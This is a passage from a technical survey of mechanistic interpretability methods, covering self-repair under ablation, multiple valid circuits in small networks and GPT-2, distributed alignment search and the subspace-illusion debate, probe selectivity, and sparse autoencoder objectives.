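Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads were a product of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so something else must cause it, at least in that model.

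The study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced and later layers are free to respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

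McGrath and colleagues explain how this can happen with a toy model. Suppose $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Normally $x$ supplies the whole output, but the total effect of ablating it is zero. If a researcher sets $x$ to 0, the second term supplies $u$ instead, so the output stays the same.

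When an attention layer in the real model was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, lowered it less. These effects were strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that had contributed 10 points would have lowered the score by only about 3.

Ranking components by the damage their removal causes can thus underrate the ones an intact network relies on most. The total effect is still the right estimand for predicting what disabling a component will do, but it is a poor guide to what the component was doing before it was disabled.

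### The choice of replacement value

An ablation can also exaggerate a component's role. The preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on questions that offer a choice between two capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons had similar effects on reworded and new questions.

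The effect of zeroing these neurons is weaker evidence than it seems that they help the model recall capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with the values they take on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could carry little information about any particular city. Zeroing them had removed a constant that the rest of the network depends on.

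The two interventions estimate different quantities, each with its own correct value. Only the second intervention is relevant to whether the neurons distinguish Paris from Stockholm. The random-neuron control could not reveal the mistake because it tests whether the choice of neurons matters, but not what those neurons contribute.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers can check every rival circuit in a tiny network. The XOR network described earlier has six hidden neurons, and its circuit interpretations and algorithm placements add up to more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

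Méloux and colleagues repeated the exercise on other small networks, varying the starting weights, the logic function and the size. As the width of the two hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that omit at least 30% of the network.

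Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, with significant decreases up to four functions and no clear change after that. This is probably the best reason to hope that large language models will be less ambiguous, since they learn a vast number of tasks and a network with more to do has less spare capacity. But they are also vastly larger than the toy networks in these experiments, and larger networks had more explanations. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

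Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. Its early layers had 128 neurons each and its last hidden layers had three. They cut the network in two and found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final part. Each of these, joined to the whole first part, gives a working circuit for the full network, so using realistic data did not remove the ambiguity. But they could only count circuits where the layers were three neurons wide. The result therefore provides little evidence about wide layers, and the objection that the networks studied are too small still has some force.

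### Many circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 conference paper by Chen, Jin and colleagues, addresses that objection more directly. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but they searched GPT-2 for a second circuit for the indirect-object task that differed from the first. Each circuit is a set of connections between components, chosen from about 32,500 connections. An optimisation procedure switches connections on or off, rewarding correct answers and small circuits. After it found one circuit, they ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

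This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each picked the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in at least one circuit. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though by a simple calculation two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. They found similar pairs for the other tasks they tried, with overlaps of 5% to 11%.

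So in a real language model too, reproducing a behaviour does not identify a unique circuit. It is less clear whether GPT-2 contains two separate mechanisms. Removing either circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, although most of the other circuit remained. If the circuits were independent pathways like $A$ and $B$, removing one would have left the behaviour intact.

The few connections they share may explain this. Twenty circuits found this way had 11 connections in common, and three of those alone were enough to get 86.7% of the answers right. Removing these three from the full model cut its accuracy to 31%. Chen and colleagues reply that no connection is indispensable, because removing any one of the three has almost no effect, and working circuits without any of them exist for each of the two possible name orders. This weakens the case for one essential core, but it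 also suggests that "indirect-object identification" may be more than one behaviour.

The three-connection circuit is also an example of a circuit that gets the right answer in a different way from the full model. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. If the two papers number heads the same way, that head is one of Wang and colleagues' Negative Name Movers, which lower the right answer's score in the intact model. A plausible explanation is that the circuit just counts names. With its other inputs set to zero, the head has no basis for attending to one word more than another, so it would lower John's score twice and Mary's once, leaving Mary with the higher score.

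A stricter metric reduces the ambiguity because matching more of the model's output excludes more candidate circuits. Chen and colleagues tried another method, Edge Pruning, with two objectives. The overlap between circuits from different runs fell as low as 6% when they only had to favour the right name. The lowest overlap was 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, so even the stricter objective didn't leave just one candidate.

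In the preprint *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) interpret such differences more mildly. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) on a single sequence-copying task, using common words in some prompts and rare words in others. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words, but connections found only with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

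A failure to find a difference could mean that the tests were too weak. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to follow two rules, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same tests detected this difference. They conclude that the circuits for common and rare words are different samples from an equivalence class of circuits, from which the algorithm they used, ACDC, chooses somewhat arbitrarily.

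ACDC tries removing connections one at a time, and leaves a connection out if removing it changes the output by less than a set threshold. If the same procedure were applied to the nodes of the two-pathway network, it would remove whichever of $A$ and $B$ it tried first and then have to keep the other. Chen and colleagues found that the order also matters in GPT-2, where visiting the heads in a different order changed the circuit ACDC produced.

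Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits can hide the problem. If a circuit includes one connection out of a component, many studies leave all of that component's outgoing connections on during the test, so the circuit they score can be much larger than the one they report. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

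The ambiguity also appears among individual neurons. Yavuz used questions that require an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer Simba and the final answer Scar. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question usually shifted the model's preference to the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In cases where the whole group shifted the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each shift it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the data. Yavuz also judged the shifts by the scores of two candidate words and did not check what the model would write.

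Using smaller or larger units doesn't necessarily help. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a preprint covering five models, found that circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Such circuits are too coarse to explain one task in particular. Circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples of it, so they are too fine to explain the task in general.

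### Circuits that change with the sample

Some differences between circuits come from the choice of prompts. Let $x$ be a prompt and $x'$ an altered version of it. Write $M_e(x)$ for the value that connection $e$ carries on $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ for the model's performance on $x$ when that connection carries $m$ instead. The importance of the connection is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big)$$

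Running the network gives this number exactly for one pair of prompts. To find a circuit for a whole task, researchers average the number over many pairs and keep the connections with the highest averages.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated exact scores for the connections in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the average score. Exact scores require separate runs for every connection, so most researchers use edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from a first derivative. With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

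They then measured how much this affects the resulting circuits. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap between two circuits (the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one) was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap would share about 72% of their connections. Newly generated or reworded prompts gave more similar circuits, with an overlap of about 0.8.

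The settings of the method mattered even more. For a version of Llama-3.2-1B on a task about predicting a later year, two combinations of settings gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections that had only three in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. On the other two tasks, every circuit from this model disagreed with it on at least 69% of prompts. Those circuits varied too, but their variation is little evidence of whether several good explanations exist, because none of them reproduced the model's behaviour well.

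Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), a preprint, reports that attention type predicts the shape of circuits better than model size does. In models with grouped-query attention, in which heads share some of their parameters, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and were stable between easy and hard inputs. In models where each head has its own parameters, circuits spread over tens or hundreds of heads and changed with difficulty. This seems to conflict with the greater variance in Llama, since Llama-3.2 uses grouped-query attention and GPT-2 does not. The two papers measured stability differently, which may explain the disagreement.

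Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability, since unstable results may come only from too few prompts or a poor approximation, which researchers can fix. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap between resampled circuits is at least 0.8. This is a reasonable check for noise, but a stable circuit can still be wrong. In the two-pathway network, an algorithm that always tries to remove $B$ first would return $\{A\}$ from every sample that includes inputs with $X = 1$. The overlap would be 1 even though the circuit leaves out half of the mechanism.

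## If an algorithm matches a network's activations, does the network run it?

A researcher can start with a candidate algorithm and look for its variables in the activations, instead of finding a circuit and then working out what it computes. Causal abstraction, the theory behind this approach, treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. The algorithm is a correct simplification of the network if interventions on it have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. The difficulty is deciding which interventions correspond, because someone has to choose which activations stand for which variable.

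### Swapping a carry

One algorithm for two-digit addition adds the ones digits, records whether there is a carry, and adds the carry to the sum of the tens digits. For example, the carry is 1 in 27 + 64 = 91 and 0 in 18 + 11 = 29.

An interchange intervention runs the algorithm on one problem, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another problem, the source. If the base is 27 + 64 and the carry comes from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the algorithm outputs 81 instead of 91. To test a network, the researcher runs it on 18 + 11 and copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry into a run on 27 + 64. If the network implements this algorithm and the researcher picked the right activations, it should also output 81.

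The test can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answer to every sum. An alternative algorithm might store the total of the ones digits (11 for the base, 9 for the source) and compute both the last digit and the carry from it. Replacing the 11 with the 9 would make this algorithm output 89.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

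$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{b,s}\big[\,N(b;\ h_V \leftarrow h_V(s)) = A(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s))\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, $b$ the base, $s$ the source, $V$ the variable and $h_V$ the activations matched to it. An IIA of 1 means that $N$ and $A$ agree on every pair tested. The score has to be compared with a baseline, because if half the pairs have the same carry in base and source, an intervention that does nothing will score 50% on a network that adds correctly.

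### Learning where to intervene

A variable may not have neurons of its own. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore looks for a direction that can run across many neurons. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, the patched activation is

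$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b\big)\,v$$

This replaces the component along $v$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. The algorithm supplies the correct output for each swap, and gradient descent adjusts $v$, but not the network's weights, so that the network produces that output as often as possible. A variable can also have several perpendicular directions. The researcher normally chooses how many, but a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number too.

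The original paper found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog"). But the representation of entailment breaks down further into representations of the individual words, so a perfect alignment did not show that the network stored entailment as a single value.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimises for a direction in a network's activations where swapping values between inputs has the right effect on the output. Any direction with that effect qualifies, including one that the network never uses when it runs without a swap.

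### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. On input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. The output gets $x$ from the third unit. The first unit also holds $x$, but its output weight is 0. The second unit is dormant, meaning that changing it would change the output, but it is 0 on every input.

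We now patch from a source of 5 into a base of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1/\sqrt2,\, 1/\sqrt2,\, 0)$. The component along $v$ is $5/\sqrt2$ for the source and $1/\sqrt2$ for the base, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$. The hidden units become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $0 + 4 + 1 = 5$, just as if we had swapped the input. But the patch never changed the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output. Instead, it activated the second unit, which is normally silent, using the difference between source and base in the first unit, which the output ignores.

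A transformer's MLP layers can contain a lot of activity that matches an algorithm without affecting the network's output. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activation space have no effect on the rest of the network.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task, using prompts that differ only in whether Mary or John comes first. They used DAS to find a direction for name order in the layer 8 MLP, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to the task. They found another in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) after layer 8. A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name, so they measured how far the logit difference fell (a fall of over 100% reverses the average preference) and how often the prediction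 flipped.

| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, ignored component removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All MLP activations in the layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, ignored component removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that isn't passed on to the rest of the network, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so the residual-stream test removed whatever doesn't affect the three Name Mover Heads. An illusion is also harder to create in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at that word's position has to pass through it.

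They could even find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and its effect was stronger than the original's.

In a further experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, patching along a direction found by DAS could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the ignored component eliminated the effect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a common way of editing facts, by making a small change to one MLP's weights, is roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction. This may explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

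### The reply from the developers of DAS

In the preprint *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the overlap between a faithful direction and directions that later layers ignore is an ordinary fact about the network's geometry. Such overlap will usually occur, they argue, because training doesn't force a network to keep its signals out of those ignored directions.

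They support this with the three-unit network. The output ignores certain combinations of the second and third units, so even the third unit's own direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, has an ignored component, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Removing it leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching 5 into 1 with only this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one unit that carries the signal.

The output is 1.8 only if the remainder keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching along the line the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their case, but with these numbers the third unit passes the test. The illusory direction also passes, because its remainder lies on the same line, so Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate good directions from bad ones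 in this network. The test should be more informative in GPT-2, where the remainder can point in many different directions.

They also question the evidence from real models. They count flipping 4% of predictions as finding nothing, and they argue that a fall in logit difference can mislead. If the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the logit difference halves but the model still chooses the same name. The warning about the metric is fair, but GPT-2 small starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name on this task. A 46.7% fall in logit difference would cut those odds to roughly 6 to 1, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together would change the answer.

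The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The matching algorithm was in effect "return the source's answer", and there were no unseen facts to test it on.

The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues accept that DAS can find faithful directions. They also accept that the labels in their toy example are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates gives the illusory direction the role of the third unit. They grant that a layer could hold two copies of a signal that cancel out, but think it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components does. Wu and colleagues accept that IIA has limitations and that DAS can overfit, and they credit the critique with improving their understanding of the method. Geiger co-authored both the reply and the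 version of the critique published in 2024.

The dispute is about whether the network uses the MLP direction to pass on name order, not about what the patches did to the output. The evidence favours Makelov and colleagues. In two experiments that do not depend on the disputed test, copying all of the layer's activations did not transmit name order, and a layer with random weights contained an equally good direction.

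### Why an unrestricted map matches almost anything

DAS looks for directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map, which is a reversible function $\varphi$ that re-expresses the activations so that each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates. The researcher swaps a variable's coordinates, then applies $\varphi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on $\varphi$, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The match holds for all swaps whose values come from actual inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

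- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1.

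The addition example shows roughly why the theorem is true. Since each problem produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated $\varphi$ can identify the problem from them and write the carry into one coordinate, even if the network never computed a carry. Swapping the carry from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 then creates a combination of coordinates that no real problem produces. $\varphi^{-1}$ can map this combination to any activations, including ones that make the network output 81, so the map does the arithmetic and the network only converts the result into an output.

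Their experiments suggest that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, the network determines whether two equalities agree, $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$. With linear maps, IIA fell sharply in the last of three layers, and earlier work had taken this drop as evidence about where the network represents each equality. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights.

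The indirect-object experiment used Pythia language models and an algorithm with one variable, which records the order of the names. A non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these models because they cannot do the task, which makes the result more worrying for anyone who relies on IIA.

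The experimental results are somewhat weaker than the theorem. An algorithm that stores $x_1$ stayed at around 50% with every map, probably because the maps were too small. For the language models, IIA was low when the test sentences contained only new names.

### What linear maps assume, and what they still let through

Restricting $\varphi$ to linear maps blocks the general theorem, but it assumes that the network stores each variable in its own linear subspace. If the network stores the carry in a curved arrangement instead, a linear search may miss it. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have such non-linear representations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable this way, though researchers who search mostly with linear methods are unlikely to find one.

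In the Pythia experiments, linear IIA roughly tracked the model's ability during training, as it should if it measures something real. But linear IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis here but admit that they cannot formally justify this preference.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. In the preprint *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found an intervention in Pythia-1B that makes it look as if the model chooses the number of a verb from the gender of its subject, as in "the man is" but "the woman are", which no competent model of English does.

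The reason is that a general linear map can read from one direction and write to another. Swapping one of its coordinates gives

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1$$

where $r$ is the direction it reads and $w$ the one it writes. For the rotations used in standard DAS, $r$ and $w$ are the same vector $v$. Suppose $g$ and $n$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, that the prompts differ by gender along $g$ and not at all along $n$, and that $n$ controls whether the model prefers "is" or "are". Setting $r = g$ and $w = g + kn$ satisfies the constraint for any $k$, so even a slight difference in gender can produce a push along $n$ that is large enough to change the verb. A rotation can mix $g$ and $n$ too, as in the three-unit network, but its push along $n$ is at most half the difference along $g$.

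A false match is harmless when the algorithm is absurd, but it matters for the carry, which researchers had proposed as a real variable in Llama-3.1-8B. Rotations had failed to find it. Sutter and colleagues added a linear map on two dimensions and found an intervention that changed the tens digit as the algorithm requires. Within those two dimensions, however, the direction that separated problems with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions lined up for subject-verb number agreement, a feature the model does use.

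They then removed both dimensions, and Llama's accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. As they acknowledge, the dimensions could play a larger role than this suggests if other parts of the model compensated for their removal (self-repair). The model may also store the carry non-linearly, in which case it could still run the algorithm even though this match is spurious.

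One response is to limit how far a map can stretch the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compares networks with each other, allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. In the formula above, if neither $r$ nor $w$ can be longer than 1, they must be equal to satisfy $r \cdot w = 1$. This rules out amplification but not the original illusion, which needs only a rotation.

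### Held-out tests and rival algorithms

Testing on new inputs can reveal that a map has memorised its training data, as it did for the non-linear maps that failed on unfamiliar names. It is less useful for detecting the other errors. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, and its effect persisted. The false matches for gender and the carry also persisted on unseen prompts. A spurious pathway can generalise fully because the directions it joins exist for every input.

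Kinds of intervention not used in training provide a harder test. For the residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues checked which heads write to it and found the ones that Wang and colleagues had identified as steering the Name Movers away from the repeated name. They also computed, without DAS, the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the residual-stream direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions. This evidence supports a much stronger claim than IIA does, but these checks were possible only because the circuit had already been worked out.

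Comparing algorithms requires base–source pairs on which they disagree, such as the swap that gives 81 under one account of addition and 89 under the other. The map must also have the same limits for each algorithm, because without limits they would all score perfectly. Even then, more than one algorithm may fit equally well, as in the small networks where Méloux and colleagues found perfect placements for both of their candidate algorithms.

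Another useful rival is an algorithm that the network almost certainly does not run. In the Llama experiments, the same kind of map could link the carry to adding or subtracting amounts other than 10, which no correct method of addition would do. If such an algorithm scores about as well as the serious candidate, a high IIA is little reason to believe that the network runs either one.

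## Do probes and sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses?

Researchers need a specific algorithm in mind to test whether a network runs it, but a probe needs only one property to look for, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a property chosen in advance. It returns thousands of features, which researchers label afterwards. People often call the results of both methods the concepts that a model uses, but neither method can show by itself that the model uses them.

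Three claims about a property such as the subject's number are easy to confuse:

- The property is decodable: a classifier can predict it from the activations.
- The model uses it: the computation behind the output depends on the activations carrying it.
- Changing it changes behaviour: overwriting "singular" with "plural" makes the model choose a different verb.

A property can be decodable without being useful for controlling the model. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a linear probe is accurate but pushing the activations along its direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. Intervening on a component also does not always show whether the model uses it. In the two-pathway network, the output depends on $A$ and $B$, yet disabling either one leaves the output unchanged. In Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network, a patch changed the output through a unit that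 is normally inactive.

### Accuracy that comes from the probe

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. If "the" is always a determiner in the training data, a probe that recognises the word can memorise its label.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label, chosen from the usual 45, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising words and remembering what it saw in training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. The results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were:

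| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have scored nearly as well on a random version of the task. When the task was to predict which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

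Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

That explanation also shows a weakness of control tasks. A probe must identify the word from the activations before it can recall the label, so its score on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem when one of its probes scored 74.48% on random labels. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020)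 objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label.

A control is more informative when it tests for a shortcut that the particular probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore used a control that shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control. The average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores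 1. Position alone therefore cannot explain the probes' scores, though other shortcuts could still contribute.

### Information that a network has no use for

Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that a network contains the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks carry information that cannot help them. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one experiment they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer.

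A probe could still predict tense with 82.8% accuracy on a balanced test from the sentence vectors of a recurrent network trained this way. Accuracy was 82.9% for the same type of network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

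Automatic rules sorted the sentences by tense but agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so tense may not have been perfectly constant. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which the network had to decide whether two strings start with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings, where it had no effect on the correct answer. A probe could tell which strings contained a *c* far more often than chance, though less often when the network's vectors were small.

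These networks are much simpler than current language models, and the experiment would be hard to repeat on a language model because almost any property of a text can help predict its next word at some point. But "the model uses tense somewhere" is a much weaker claim than "the model used tense to produce this answer", and decodability establishes neither.

### Changing one property without changing others

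In causal probing, a researcher uses a probe to decide how to alter the activations so that they encode a different value of the property, then lets the network finish its computation. The result is informative only if the intervention changed the intended property and nothing else.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both requirements in BERT. The model had to fill in the verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The interventions were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and leave that of the nearer noun ("keys") alone. The researchers used separately trained probes to measure both properties in the altered activations. Completeness is how closely the target property matches its intended new value, and selectivity is how little the other property changes. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity"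 for something else.) Both scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method, in BERT's final layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| AlterRep: push activations across a linear probe's boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM: follow the gradient of a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP: delete the directions that linear probes rely on | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Each method has a strength setting, and increasing it tends to make the intervention more complete but damages the other property, so no method fully achieved both. Methods based on non-linear probes balanced the two properties best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did in layers 10 to 12.

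Deleting a property worked worst. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because the subject of every English sentence is either singular or plural, so activations with number deleted correspond to no possible input and are unlike anything the evaluation probes were trained on. If so, completeness may have been low partly because those probes were unreliable on the altered activations.

In most settings, AlterRep cut BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to almost zero, so the model nearly always chose the wrong form of the verb. This is strong evidence that the intervention controls the choice of verb form, but weaker evidence about how BERT represents subjects, because the final layer at the blank is where the model is about to output the verb. Since the verb agrees with the subject, a direction for "plural subject" in that layer could just as well represent "plural verb".

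The interventions are also evaluated with probes. A later layer might use the subject's number in a form that these probes don't detect, or might not use the form that they do detect. More recent methods may improve the trade-off, but they don't remove this problem. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) introduces an intervention that was perfectly complete on several grammatical tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and usually had a better balance than AlterRep and FGSM, but it relies on validation probes to measure this.

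### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Probes find only properties that someone thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to remove this limitation. Given an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes a longer list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero, and tries to rebuild $x$ from it:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

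Here $\sigma$ is a function that keeps the numbers from being negative and sets many of them to zero. Each number in $f(x)$ is called a latent, and each has a direction in activation space, given by a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\, S\big(f(x)\big)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises having many or large latents active, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A common choice for $S$ is the sum of the latents. Another version, called TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents.

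The wrong dictionary can have a low loss. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, can represent a blue square with two of them, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one.

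Both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation perfectly, so they differ only in their sparsity penalty. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the activation for a blue square is their sum. The six-latent dictionary uses two latents, each with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2. The nine-latent dictionary uses one latent with a value of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, even though this network was built from six parts.

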